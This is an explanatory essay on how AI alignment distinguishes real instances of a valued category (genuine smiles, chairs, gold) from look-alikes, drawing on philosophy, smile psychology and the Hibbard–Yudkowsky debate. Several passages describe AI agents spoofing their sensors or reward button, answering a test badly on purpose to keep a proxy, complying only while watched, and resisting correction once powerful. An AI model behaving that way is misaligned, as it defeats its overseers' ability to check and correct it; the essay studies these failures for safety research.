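# Telling real instances of a valued category from look-alikes

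## Real instances, look-alikes and three kinds of mistake

Telling real instances of a valued category from look-alikes is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It arises when people want a system to value some kind of thing but the system can observe only appearances. Smiles are one example. When a joke amuses someone, muscles in the cheeks pull up the corners of the mouth. In the nineteenth century, the French physician Guillaume Duchenne showed that an electric current through the cheek can make the same muscles contract, which produces the shape of a smile without any amusement. A person who asks an AI system for more smiles almost certainly wants the kind that jokes produce, not the kind produced by a current.

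People respond to a similar difference in smiles. *People Anticipate Others' Genuine Smiles, But Not Polite Smiles*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports an experiment with electrical sensors on participants' faces. Participants engaged smile-related muscles when they expected a genuine smile but not when they expected a polite one, which suggests that genuine smiles are the more valuable social reward.

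A photograph of a chair raises the same difficulty. Nobody can sit on it, but a camera at the right distance may record much the same pixels from the photograph as from a chair. A household robot told to put six chairs round a table could prop up six photographs instead if it relies only on its camera.

An agent is a person or machine that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The valued category is the kind of thing the agent's designers intend it to value, such as genuine smiles. A real instance belongs to that category, whether or not anyone can tell. A look-alike looks like a member of the category but does not belong to it.

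The agent observes only what reaches its sensors. From these observations it builds a world model, an internal account of what exists and how it produces the observations. Most of a world model consists of latent variables, which the agent infers and never directly observes, such as whether a man is amused. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how human values relate to the world, argues that people's values depend mostly on latent variables. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the photon counts at their own eyes. They also care about internal differences between things that look the same, such as a real smile and a rictus grin. And they want these things to be true, not just to believe them. For example, someone may hope that a person missing for ten years is living happily, and never find out.

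Few designers could write down rules for what makes a smile genuine. In value learning, an AI system instead acquires its goals from examples, feedback or behaviour. Each example has a label, which is a person's or program's judgement of whether it belongs to the category. Feedback is often a reward, a numerical score that training pushes the system to increase.

Labels and rewards are easy to confuse with the thing they are meant to indicate. *Environmental goals*, a page on Arbital, a reference website on AI alignment, illustrates the difference. Someone wants an agent to put an apricot on a plate. The agent sees the room through a video camera, and a human observer presses a reward button on seeing an apricot there. As long as button presses coincide with real apricots, learning to get the reward is the same as learning to deliver the apricot. This stops being true once the agent can easily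 make fake apricots that fool the observer, or can take control of the button.

Learning from behaviour leaves a different gap. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) represents a person's values as a function V over outcomes. The AI system watches what the person does, forms its own estimate, V′, and maximises V′. But many different versions of V can produce the same behaviour. As *The Pointers Problem* observes, a person's choices reveal nothing about how much they value the happiness of people those choices never affect.

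Mismatched concepts can mislead the learner too. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) describes grid worlds in which the only way to one goal runs through features called notches. A person whose picture of the grid leaves out the notches therefore heads for the other goal. A learner that does not know this may conclude that the person prefers the goal they chose, when the one reached through the notches would have been worth more to them. The paper compares such a learner with one that jointly infers the person's picture of the grid and their reward.

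### The joke and the current

An agent can miss the valued category in at least three ways. In a perceptual error, the agent values the right category but mistakes something else for a member of it, as when a robot that seeks chairs mistakes a photograph of a chair for a real one. With a proxy target, the agent pursues something correlated with the valued category instead of the category itself. For example, the robot might seek camera images of chairs, and real chairs are only one way to get them. With a misdrawn category, the agent learns a concept that matches the intended one on the examples it has seen but differs on others. A robot trained on many chairs but no photographs of chairs might learn a concept that covers anything with the right outline.

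These failures can also be sorted by their source. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) categorises sources of misalignment for agents that learn from reward. Familiar worries in that field include badly specified reward functions and shifts between training conditions and later use. The three mistakes concern what the agent ends up believing and valuing, and a single badly specified reward could leave an agent with a proxy target or a misdrawn category.

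A small example shows how they differ. Its closest precedent is in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). As the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies recounts it, programmers give an AI the goal of making people smile and imagine it telling funny jokes, but the AI could instead paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile.

Suppose that an agent has two options. It can tell a joke, which produces a genuine smile with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the face still. Or it can pass a current through the cheek, which produces the shape of a smile with certainty and no genuine smile at all. To predict what the agent will do, one needs its beliefs and its values separately. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay on means and ends, sets out the standard scheme. A utility function U gives each outcome a number. A probability function P gives the chance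 of each outcome, given each action. The expected utility of an action a is then

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o,

and the agent picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose an agent values genuine smiles, so that U is 1 for a genuine smile and 0 for anything else. If it knows the facts, the joke scores 0.6 and the current scores 0, so it tells the joke. A second agent has the same values but falsely believes that every smile-shape is a genuine smile. It is certain that the current will produce a genuine smile, so the current scores 1 and the agent uses it. If this agent learns the truth, the current's score falls to 0 and it tells the joke instead. It doesn't have to be fully convinced to switch, because the joke scores higher as soon as the agent's probability that the current's smile is genuine drops below 0.6.

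An agent that values the shape of the mouth also uses the current, even if it knows that the result is a spasm. Its U is 1 for any upturned mouth, so learning that nobody was amused doesn't change its expected utilities, which stay at 1 for the current and 0.6 for the joke.

| Agent | Joke | Current | Current, after someone explains the spasm | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values genuine smiles, knows the facts | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | Tells the joke |
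| Values genuine smiles, believes every smile-shape is genuine | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | Uses the current, then changes to the joke |
| Values the shape | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | Uses the current and carries on |

So more facts correct perceptual error but not the other two mistakes, because facts change P but not U. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, someone wants to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. If they came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, they would stop wanting to give it to her, but they would want her to live exactly as much as before.

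This suggests testing an agent by telling it that a look-alike fooled it and seeing what it does next. The result can be misleading, because an agent that values genuine smiles but distrusts the tester may keep using the current. An agent that values the shape may switch to jokes for as long as it expects someone to take the electrodes away. The test also works only if the agent has a real choice. If jokes are the only option, every agent in the table tells jokes, and their behaviour doesn't show which is which.

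Arbital proposes a toy problem with this structure and describes it as untested. During training, limits on the agent's actions ensure that it gets reward only when the intended state of affairs holds. The limits are then loosened, and the agent gains easier ways to get reward without bringing that state about. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* calls for a demonstration under similar conditions, in which an algorithm still pursues the real object when it could spoof its own senses, such as by putting a picture in front of its webcam.

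### Telling a proxy target from a misdrawn category

The last row of the table covers two different agents. One might have learned from rewards based on how many upturned mouths a camera counted. This agent has a proxy target, since it may understand amusement very well, because that helps it predict faces, and still have no goal that involves amusement. The other might have learned from photographs labelled "genuine smile" or "not a smile", none of which showed a spasm. It tries to produce genuine smiles, but its category is misdrawn because its concept of a genuine smile includes spasms.

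An agent with a misdrawn category and an agent with a proxy target are hard to tell apart from outside, because both use the current and both carry on after hearing the facts. But the agent with the proxy target may represent the intended category without pursuing it. If someone asks both agents to sort cases into genuine smiles and spasms, that agent may sort them correctly, while the agent with the misdrawn category will put the spasms with the genuine smiles. The sorting test provides only evidence, because an agent can pursue a proxy without ever having formed the intended concept, and one that has formed it might sort badly on purpose if it would lose the electrodes by answering honestly.

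Better examples, such as a few spasms labelled "not a smile", may correct a misdrawn category. The agent with the proxy target would learn nothing new from those labels, so somebody has to change what it pursues. Better examples also have limits. The alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, notes that labels meant to pick out strawberries also fit "objects which come from strawberry farms" and whatever leads a person to press the labelling button, because each label results from a chain of causes.

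Facts can correct a misdrawn category in one case, where the agent's goal is to produce whatever its designers mean by a genuine smile and it treats its current concept as a guess about their meaning. It is then a fact about the designers that they never meant to include spasms, so the agent's mistake is one of belief. Most of the difficulty then lies in giving the agent that goal.

If an agent's values are already fixed, further training has to alter them, which has drawbacks. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers limiting how much training updates an AI's desires. Such limits can help prevent specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective in a way nobody wanted. But they leave the AI to extend its existing concepts to new situations.

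### Why value the category itself

The basic argument for giving an agent the category as its goal is that the agent then has reason to check its perceptions and to welcome a person who points out its errors. Suppose an agent values genuine smiles and thinks it 70 per cent likely that the current produces them. If it acts at once, it uses the current, with an expected utility of 0.7. Suppose instead that it can first run a test that settles the question. With probability 0.7, the test shows that the current works, and the agent uses it for a utility of 1. With probability 0.3, the test rules the current out, and the agent uses the joke instead, for 0.6. The expected utility with the test is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, so the test is worth 0.18 to the agent.

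The same test is worth nothing to an agent that values the shape, because that agent scores 1 either way. It has reason to look for easier ways to produce the appearance, and pursuing a proxy hard enough can leave people worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

The argument has two limits. An agent that is certain the current works gains nothing from the test, even if it values exactly the right category, so it also needs some doubt about its own judgement. And the argument gives an agent a reason to welcome correction only of its beliefs. An agent with a misdrawn category will check just as carefully whether things belong to that category, but the argument gives it no reason to let anyone redraw the boundary.

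A commenter on *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* doubts that an agent can value the category at all, arguing that nobody can value what they cannot perceive. On this view, if you know the moon only through the image overhead, you will protect that image, and a circle of white paper will do just as well. The commenter also points to bodybuilders who use synthol to fake the appearance of muscle. The result hardly looks like muscle, so the commenter suspects that the bodybuilders have failed to notice what they wanted, and are not simply content to fool other people.

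*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* answers a similar objection, that a mother who helps her son really wants only to believe that he is well. She may die pushing him out of the path of a truck, which leaves her no belief to enjoy. She had to imagine his survival in order to choose, but her goal was his actual survival. That seems right, and it shows that an agent's goal can lie outside its own head. The objection is stronger as a claim about learning. If no observation in training distinguishes the moon from the paper, those observations can't favour a goal about the moon over a goal about white circles, and the designers must get the preference from somewhere else.

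### The narrow form of the problem

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Goal-concept identification*, considers a small version of the task, which is how to tell a very capable AI "give me a strawberry, and not a fake plastic strawberry either". The aim is a local goal that distinguishes edible strawberries from plastic ones, or nontoxic from poisonous ones, well enough to give someone a strawberry.

He treats safe planning and side effects as separate problems, though the AI might mug somebody for the strawberry or cause damage while getting it. He also sets aside the task of identifying every component of human value that such side effects might affect. He postpones philosophical doubt about what "strawberry" ought to mean, supposing that people have a good enough idea of what they intend as long as nobody is deliberately trying to fool them. He expects the goal to work alongside other safeguards, such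 as keeping the AI's overall impact low.

Even this version assumes a lot about the machine. A commenter on Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* doubted that anyone could think clearly about such problems, or tell which of them are real, without a more specific account of what a goal and a concept are. Someone replied on the same page that a concept sorts states of the world into positive and negative instances, and that a goal concept describes the set of worlds the agent tries to steer towards, but conceded that a separable goal is a more ephemeral notion in a modern neural network trained by reinforcement. The same difficulty applies to the joke and the current, because the calculations there need beliefs and values that somebody can write down separately. In a network without that division, the tester may learn only that the system used the current and whether it did so again after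 being told about the spasm.

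## What makes gold, a chair or a smile genuine

Smiles caused by a joke and by an electric current are easy to classify, because hardly anyone would call a muscle spasm a genuine smile. It is harder when people disagree, as they may about whether a doll's chair is a chair or whether a shop assistant's polite smile is genuine. Before an agent can value real instances of a category, something has to determine which instances are real, and this differs between sorts of category. Whether something is gold depends on what it is made of. Whether something is a chair depends largely on who made it and why. Whether a smile is genuine depends on what caused it, and also on what the person asking for smiles had in mind.

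### Gold, water and hidden structure

Gold and water are natural kinds, roughly groupings that exist in nature whether or not people have noticed them. In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued against a traditional view of words like "gold", on which the word gets its meaning from a description in the speaker's head, such as "heavy yellow metal that doesn't rust", and applies to whatever fits.

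In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke imagines discovering that gold looks yellow only because of an optical illusion and is really blue. Kripke argues that newspapers would then report that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. A substance can also look like gold without being gold, as iron pyrites (fool's gold) does, and some other substance might pass every everyday test for gold and still not be gold. On Kripke's account, something is gold because it has atomic number 79, which means that each nucleus has 79 protons. People could therefore trade real gold for thousands of years before anyone knew about protons.

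Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, reaches a similar conclusion with a story about two planets. He calls the set of things a term is true of its "extension", so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits. He then imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and seas is not H2O but a liquid with a long, complicated chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can distinguish XYZ from water. It tastes the same and quenches thirst, and the English speakers of Twin Earth call it "water".

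Putnam sets the story in 1750, before anyone on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart. Oscar, on Earth, has exactly the same thoughts and feelings as his counterpart on Twin Earth, but his word "water" applies to H2O while his counterpart's applies to XYZ. A speaker's thoughts and feelings therefore do not by themselves determine what a word applies to. If Oscar had visited Twin Earth and called the liquid there "water", he would have been wrong, although nobody at the time could have corrected him.

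Putnam explains this by looking at how people teach a word by pointing. Someone who points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water" assumes that it holds the same liquid as most of what they and other speakers call "water". If the glass turns out to hold gin, they will withdraw the definition. If the assumption is right, anything else counts as water when it is the same liquid as the sample. Scientists may take any amount of time to find out whether two samples are the same liquid, and later work can overturn even their most confident answer. So people in 1850 knew more than people in 1750 about what was water, but the word had not changed its meaning. In this sense, something can be a real instance whether or not anyone can tell.

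The same account explains how people can want things they cannot recognise. Putnam admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees are identical. But when he says "elm", the word still applies to elms and not to beeches. If he ordered an elm for his garden and a beech arrived, he would have the wrong tree, even if he never found out. This is also an answer to the view, mentioned earlier, that nobody can value what they cannot perceive.

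Critics have questioned the Twin Earth argument, which, as lecture notes from the University of Washington point out, depends on agreeing that XYZ is not water. Someone could reply that there are two kinds of water. Something like this happened with jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and people went on calling both jade. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Kripke's belief in hidden essences does not fit the way scientists classify things, and that without such essences Putnam's view cannot support his own intuition about Twin Earth. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each carry an extra neutron, shows that classification is less tidy than the Twin Earth story suggests. A chemist may count it as a form of water, but mice that drink nothing else eventually die.

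A defender can reply that people's purposes help to decide which kind of sameness matters, and that hidden facts then determine whether two things are the same in that way. Putnam (1982) moved some way toward this view in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, saying that he would translate a Twin Earth speaker's "water" as "water". Whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating. A thirsty visitor could drink XYZ, but a chemist who wanted hydrogen from it might not get any. In both cases, whether XYZ will do as water depends on what the liquid is and does, not on how it looks.

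This reply seems right, but accepting it means that chemistry no longer determines the one kind of sameness that counts. A person who teaches "water" by pointing at samples therefore also has to convey which kind of sameness they mean.

### Shape, function and the maker's intention

Chemical analysis is little help in identifying chairs, since a wooden chair and a wooden table can be made of the same material. Chairs are artifacts, things people make for a purpose. Three obvious candidates for what makes something a chair are its shape, its function and its maker's intention.

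The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that young children sort things more by perceptual features such as shape, and start to consider function or intention quite late. Adults give function more weight. In a 1986 experiment by the psychologist Lance Rips, people read about an object that looked like an umbrella but that a manufacturer had made as a lampshade, and they tended to call it a lampshade.

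In *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, Malt and Johnson (1989) tested whether an object's function determines which category it belongs to. They asked people to describe what ordinary things such as boats and sweaters are for, in enough detail to distinguish each from similar things. After checking the answers with new groups of people, they had 12 categories. Forty people then read descriptions of objects and rated whether each belonged to a category, from 1 ("definitely is not") to 7 ("definitely is").

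Some objects kept their usual function but had strange features. One "sweater" was made of rubber, with buckles across the back and sleeves that ended in gloves, though people wore it over a shirt for warmth. Normal objects scored 6.58 on average and strange ones 4.35. Five of the 12 strange objects fell below the midpoint, so the right function was not enough. The seven that scored higher are harder to interpret, because Malt and Johnson thought in retrospect that several of them had not looked strange enough.

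A second experiment, with 56 people, kept the objects' normal appearance but changed their function. One "boat" had a sail, an anchor and wooden sides, but it collected sea life under sterile conditions and allowed nobody on board. Seven of the 12 objects scored above the midpoint even though their descriptions ruled out their normal function. Malt and Johnson conclude that function is not strictly necessary either. But the average score in this condition was only 4.14, where 4 meant "can't decide". Many people were probably unsure about these objects.

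Malt and Johnson respond to the objection that the experimenters defined each function too narrowly, and that a boat is for carrying anything over water. They argue that a definition this broad would also cover rafts and life preservers, so function would no longer separate boats from other things.

People are relaxed about the boundaries of artifact categories. They consider a penguin fully a bird, however odd, but a lamp only sort of furniture. When an artifact is hard to classify, they are more willing to say you can call it whichever you want. So there may be no fact about whether some odd object is a chair, in which case an agent would waste its time trying to find out.

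The other candidate is the maker's intention. The psychologist Paul Bloom proposed in "Intention, History, and Artifact Concepts" (1996) that a chair is something successfully created with the intention that it be the same kind of thing as earlier chairs. Observers can't see this intention, so they infer it from the object's shape and possible uses. If something looks like a chair and would work as one, the best explanation is usually that somebody meant to make a chair. This would explain why shape and function both influence people's judgements but neither decides them. It also fits the rubber sweater, since someone trying to make a sweater would be very unlikely to put buckles across the back.

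Kelemen and Carey (2007) also look to the maker, but they focus on the function the designer intended. In their view, this original function is the artifact's essence and determines its surface properties, the uses it can serve and the kind it belongs to.

The two accounts differ on the boat that collects sea life. Its designer never intended it to carry people, so if boats are for carrying people, Kelemen and Carey's account seems to exclude it. Bloom's account could include it, because a designer might well intend to build a boat for collecting samples. People's lukewarm ratings don't show which account is right, because they weren't told whether the designer thought of it as a boat.

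Three borderline objects show how the criteria differ: a stage prop that collapses when an actor sits on it, a doll's chair, and a tree stump that walkers use as a seat. An ordinary chair with a broken leg is a useful comparison.

| Object | Has the shape of a chair | Seats a person | Somebody made it to be a chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair with a broken leg | Yes | No | Yes |
| Collapsing stage prop | Yes | No | No, only to look like one |
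| Doll's chair | Yes, in miniature | No | Arguable |
| Tree stump | No | Yes | No |

A broken chair and a stage prop can have the same shape, and both will drop anyone who sits on them. Most people would still call the broken one a real chair and the prop a fake, though the only difference is what the maker intended. A tree stump is also evidence against defining a chair by its function, because people can sit on it comfortably but would probably call it a seat, not a chair. If somebody carved a back into the stump, it would become a chair, even though most of the wood would be the same.

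The doll's chair is less clear, because the toymaker may have meant to make either a very small chair or a model of one. People call it a chair, but they call many representations by the names of the things represented. Bloom and Markson, in *Intention and analogy in children's naming of pictorial representations*, discuss why children call a statue of a clothespin "a clothespin". Children may attend only to shape, or they may extend a name to any representation of the object and use shape as a clue to what somebody meant to represent. If adults also extend names to representations, calling the toy a chair is no more evidence that it is one than saying "that's a chair" about a photograph.

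Sometimes an individual object's history matters as well as its kind. Gelman (2013) argues in *Artifacts and essentialism* that people's concepts of individual artifacts include the object's history, which nobody can see. A woman who wants the chair her grandfather built will not accept an exact copy, even though the copy is a real chair.

The maker's intention is the most convincing test of whether these objects are genuine, but a person asking for chairs may care more about having somewhere to sit. If the household robot from earlier brought six genuine chairs with broken legs, they would be little use at dinner. Six stumps would be much more useful, although none of them is a chair.

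### What "real" rules out

The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962) that "real" does not name a property that all real things share. When people call something a real duck, they mean to rule out some particular way of not being one, such as being a decoy, a toy or a picture. You need to know which of these they are ruling out to understand what they mean by "real".

Bynoe's *Austin & 'Reality'* illustrates the point with a magician who asks a volunteer to confirm that a hat is ordinary. The volunteer turns it over without knowing what kind of abnormality to look for. Austin thought that "intentionally" works similarly. The Grice Club (2010), a philosophy blog, quotes his remark that "I ate my dinner intentionally" makes sense only when somebody has suggested that the eating might have been unintentional.

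On this account, a child who owns a doll's chair can truthfully say that it's a real chair and not just a drawing, but a tired visitor who asks for a real chair wants to exclude things too small to sit on. Similarly, a gold-plated ring has a coating of real gold but is not a real gold ring.

Whether something is "real" is still a matter of fact. Once a buyer has said that they don't want plating, the composition of the ring determines whether it is acceptable. Austin's point is that the facts can't settle whether something is real until someone specifies what "real" is meant to exclude. In ordinary conversation, the context usually makes this clear. Context is less reliable when the listener is an agent that can produce look-alikes nobody has thought of, because the speaker cannot have had those in mind.

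### The muscles of a smile

Two muscles produce most of the movement in the smiles that psychologists have studied. The zygomaticus major runs from the cheekbone to the corner of the mouth and pulls the lips up. The orbicularis oculi circles the eye socket. When its outer part contracts, it lifts the cheek, narrows the eye and creases the skin at the eye's outer corner.

*A Novel Test of the Duchenne Marker* recounts how Duchenne used electric current to move single facial muscles, so he could compare the resulting expressions with those people make by themselves. In 1862 he reported that the muscle around the eye contracts when people smile from spontaneous enjoyment but not when they pose. Psychologists now call a smile that includes this eye muscle a Duchenne smile.

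Duchenne caused the contraction from outside the body, whereas tetanus causes a true spasm from within. The tetanus bacterium makes a toxin that blocks the nerve signals that normally limit muscle contraction, so the muscles lock. In the face, this can produce a fixed grin, called *risus sardonicus*, in a patient who may be conscious, frightened and in severe pain.

A face moved by the current or the disease doesn't express anything, even if the person is happy. Suppose a volunteer in an experiment like Duchenne's is enjoying the day when the current pulls up the corners of his mouth. He feels joy and his mouth has the shape of a smile, but he isn't smiling with joy, because the joy didn't produce the shape. As with chairs, whether a smile is genuine partly depends on how it came about.

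### Whether the eyes give joy away

If Duchenne was right, anyone could check whether a smile was joyful by looking for the crease around the eyes. Many psychologists have accepted something like this, and according to a magazine article from the Association for Psychological Science, most consider the Duchenne smile the sole indicator of true enjoyment.

Ekman, Davidson and Friesen (1990) found evidence for this idea in *The Duchenne smile*. They recorded people's faces, brain activity and reported feelings while they watched pleasant and unpleasant films. Duchenne smiles were more common during the pleasant films and, unlike other smiles, went with reports of positive emotion and differences in activity between the two sides of the brain. However, a marker that is more common among happy people can still be common among everyone else.

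Later studies found that people can often produce the crease on purpose. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes an experiment in which Gunnery and her colleagues asked 96 students to smile at a camera while acting out different situations. Some situations called for real pleasure, such as getting a good exam grade, and others for fake pleasure, such as getting a present they didn't much like. Coders found Duchenne smiles in 31 per cent of the smiles for real pleasure and 24 per cent of those for fake pleasure. All the smiles were deliberate, since the students were role-playing, yet over a quarter had the crease.

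In another experiment, Krumhuber and Manstead filmed 32 people who either watched something amusing or pretended to be amused. The share of Duchenne smiles was very similar in the two conditions. Duchenne smiles involved a stronger pull at the mouth than other smiles, which suggests that the crease at the eyes may be a side effect of smiling hard. Gosselin and colleagues found some support for this when they asked people to move one facial muscle at a time. Many who tried to raise only the corners of the mouth also tightened their eyes, and they did so more often the harder they pulled.

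In *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile*, Girard, Cohn and colleagues (2021) analysed 751 spontaneous smiles from 136 people during tasks that were not all pleasant. The participants heard a joke, improvised a song and sang it loudly, sat near a dartboard while someone threw darts at it, and held a hand in ice water. After each task, they rated how strongly they had felt various emotions.

Spice (2021) reports in *"Smiling Eyes" Likely Don't Signify True Happiness After All* that Duchenne smiles made up 90 per cent of the smiles that came with positive emotion and 80 per cent of those that came without it.

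By these figures, the crease is weak evidence that a smile is joyful. If 50 of 100 smiles are joyful, 45 of those 50 have the crease, and so do 40 of the others. The chance that a creased smile is joyful is therefore 45/85, or about 53 per cent, hardly better than the 50 per cent an observer could have assumed without looking. A missing crease is more informative, because only 5 of the 15 smiles without one, or 33 per cent, are joyful.

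An earlier conference paper by Girard, Shandar and colleagues, also called *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile*, shows how much of the apparent link between eye constriction and amusement comes from the strength of the smile. When the analysis left out the mouth, an increase of one standard deviation in eye constriction went with 0.22 standard deviations more amusement. When it included the mouth, this fell to 0.08, with credible values from −0.02 to 0.17, while the figure for the mouth was 0.25. Among strong smiles, more eye constriction did go with more amusement, but the whole model explained less than a third of the variation in how amused people said they were.

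These results come only from participants aged 18 to 30 who lived in the United States. Participants also rated their feelings once per task, not once per smile, so someone who enjoyed one moment of an unpleasant task might have reported little enjoyment. That could make any facial marker look weaker than it is, but it is less likely to explain why the mouth was a better marker than the eyes, since the researchers compared both with the same ratings.

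Some psychologists still defend the marker. Sheldon and colleagues, in *Duchenne Smiles as Honest Signals of Chronic Positive Mood*, argue that the Duchenne smile evolved to show that a person is generally happy, and that unhappy people find it difficult to produce. A reply, *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, re-examines the studies they cite and finds them mostly inconclusive, irrelevant, incomplete or misread. It concludes that no empirical article fully supports the idea that these smiles indicate only positive feeling. The experiments with deliberate smiles also make it hard to believe that the crease is difficult to fake.

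The crease around the eyes may accompany strong feeling of any kind. In *Darwin's Duchenne*, Mattson, Cohn and colleagues (2013) examine Charles Darwin's proposal that babies tighten their eyes in strong distress as well as in strong joy. A happy face can also lack the crease. Botulinum toxin smooths crow's feet by weakening the muscle that makes them, so someone who has had the treatment may be delighted and show little creasing.

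Spice reports that judges who watched videos of the smiles in Girard's study nevertheless tended to guess that people with Duchenne smiles felt more positive emotion. In the experiment described earlier, people anticipated genuine smiles but not polite ones, and the Association for Psychological Science explains that the muscles round the eye marked a smile as genuine. The experiment may therefore show that people find smiles that crease the eyes rewarding, whether or not the person smiling feels joy.

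### Polite smiles and other smiles without joy

Some psychologists think that dividing smiles into joyful and false is a mistake, because people also smile for purposes that have little to do with joy. *Functional Smiles* (Rychlowska, Jack and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three types by their social function and gives an example of each. Reward smiles express pleasure or reward somebody else's behaviour, as when a person has just got their dream job. Affiliative smiles show goodwill and help to form bonds, as when a person thanks someone for help in a shop. Dominance smiles assert status, as when a person passes an enemy after winning an important prize.

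To find out what people expect these smiles to look like, the researchers generated 2,400 random facial animations. Each raised one or both corners of the mouth and added one to four other movements. They analysed the answers of 43 students, who sorted every animation into one of the three types or marked it as something else. Reward smiles turned out to be symmetrical, with raised eyebrows. Affiliative smiles had pressed lips, and dominance smiles were lopsided, with a wrinkled nose and a raised upper lip.

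The researchers then showed the resulting smiles to 104 other students and asked whether a label fitted each one. On a scale where 0 means guessing, sensitivity was 0.81 for reward smiles, 0.77 for dominance smiles and only 0.38 for affiliative smiles. Students often mistook reward smiles for affiliative ones, so friendly and joyful smiles are easy to confuse even in animations built to be typical. Because the study tested only what observers expect, it can't show that people who feel pleasure actually make the reward smile.

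In *Modeling the 'Kiss my Ass'-Smile*, Hladký, Cang and colleagues (2024) gave thirty people an online job interview with a virtual interviewer that made rude remarks, such as telling them that their outfit didn't suit them. Each participant then watched the recording and explained every smile. The participants had smiled 199 times, but only 5 per cent of their descriptions of how they had felt were positive, and 66 per cent were about shame or related feelings. Of the 364 reasons they gave for smiling, 65 per cent concerned the relationship with the interviewer. They had smiled to keep things friendly, to distance themselves or to hide what they felt. These reports came from psychology students watching themselves on video, so some may be rationalisations. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a smile without joy is failed or counterfeit.

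A polite smile is a real smile without joy. The person makes it, usually for a reason, and other people understand it. It differs from the grin of tetanus as a real chair differs from a stage prop, and from a delighted smile in what the person feels. Austin's question about what "real" is meant to exclude therefore matters here. If somebody asks for real smiles and wants to exclude only spasms, polite smiles will do, and an agent could satisfy the request by asking people to smile for a photograph. If they also want to exclude politeness, they are asking for smiles that joy produces, and no crease beside the eye will reliably identify those. If they want people to be happy, an agent should count someone quietly enjoying a book with a straight face.

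## An AI taught to value smiles

An early proposal for safe AI would have made human happiness the machine's goal and taught it to recognise happiness partly from faces. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) argued against controlling machines with rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Rules are always ambiguous, and he worried that a super-intelligent machine would search them for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead, above all an unconditional love for all humans.

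He proposed that people first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones as innate values. Human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour had led to it, and unhappiness would discourage whatever behaviour had caused it.

Hibbard suggested that machines could learn to predict future happiness and use the predictions as values, along with measures of health and wealth, rather than counting smiles. He also warned against maximising a single number such as average happiness, because that might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother, who values each of her children and gives her energy to whichever one needs it.

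### Mannequins, dolls and smiley faces

Yudkowsky was already objecting to this plan on a public mailing list in May 2003. Hibbard (2003) quotes and answers the objection in a post titled *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. SIAI was the institute where Yudkowsky worked, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky argued that a machine with these values could satisfy them by drugging people into euphoria, or by making quintillions of microscopic mannequins with happy faces. The machine would appear to work until it had the physical power to replace people with mannequins and expected to win any resulting fight.

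Hibbard replied that this described a crude reflex, not an intelligent mind. He argued that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family life, friends, freedom and enough to eat, and unhappiness goes with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He himself, for example, values the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but his model of the world never leads him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

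The example shows that a simple value can grow into attachment to a real person, but not that this would happen in a machine. Hibbard presumably cares about his wife as well as the sound, so he doesn't want the doll. A machine that cared only about the sound might understand her just as well and use that understanding to find easier ways to produce the sound.

In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard revised his design to use two simultaneous learning processes, because fixed recognition now seemed unsafe to him in a world that intelligent machines would be changing. The first process would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognised. The second would learn how to behave, reinforced by the happiness that the first recognised. He also wanted machines to give heavy weight to long-term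 happiness, so that they wouldn't provide immediate pleasure that led to later misery. To remove any incentive to kill unhappy people, he suggested continuing to count people after death, at the unhappiest possible value.

By 2005, the objection had changed to one about smiling dolls. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) replied that the objection assumed humans could recognise people and their happiness better than a super-intelligent machine could, an assumption he called absurd.

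The molecular smiley faces came from a book chapter that Yudkowsky circulated in draft in 2006. In it he quoted Hibbard's 2001 plan and asked whether a machine built on it would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*. He objected that Yudkowsky had followed the quotation with a story about a failed army neural network, although Hibbard had never proposed using a network like it. He argued that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smiley faces. He also said that Yudkowsky should criticise Hibbard's 2004 design, which had replaced the 2001 plan.

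Yudkowsky answered the next day that the AI is the code, so there is no separate AI that could look the code over and return it if it does the wrong thing. While the AI is young, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody corrects it about them. Once it can make them, correction comes too late, because a vast number of smiley faces will outweigh any number of frowning programmers in the AI's values.

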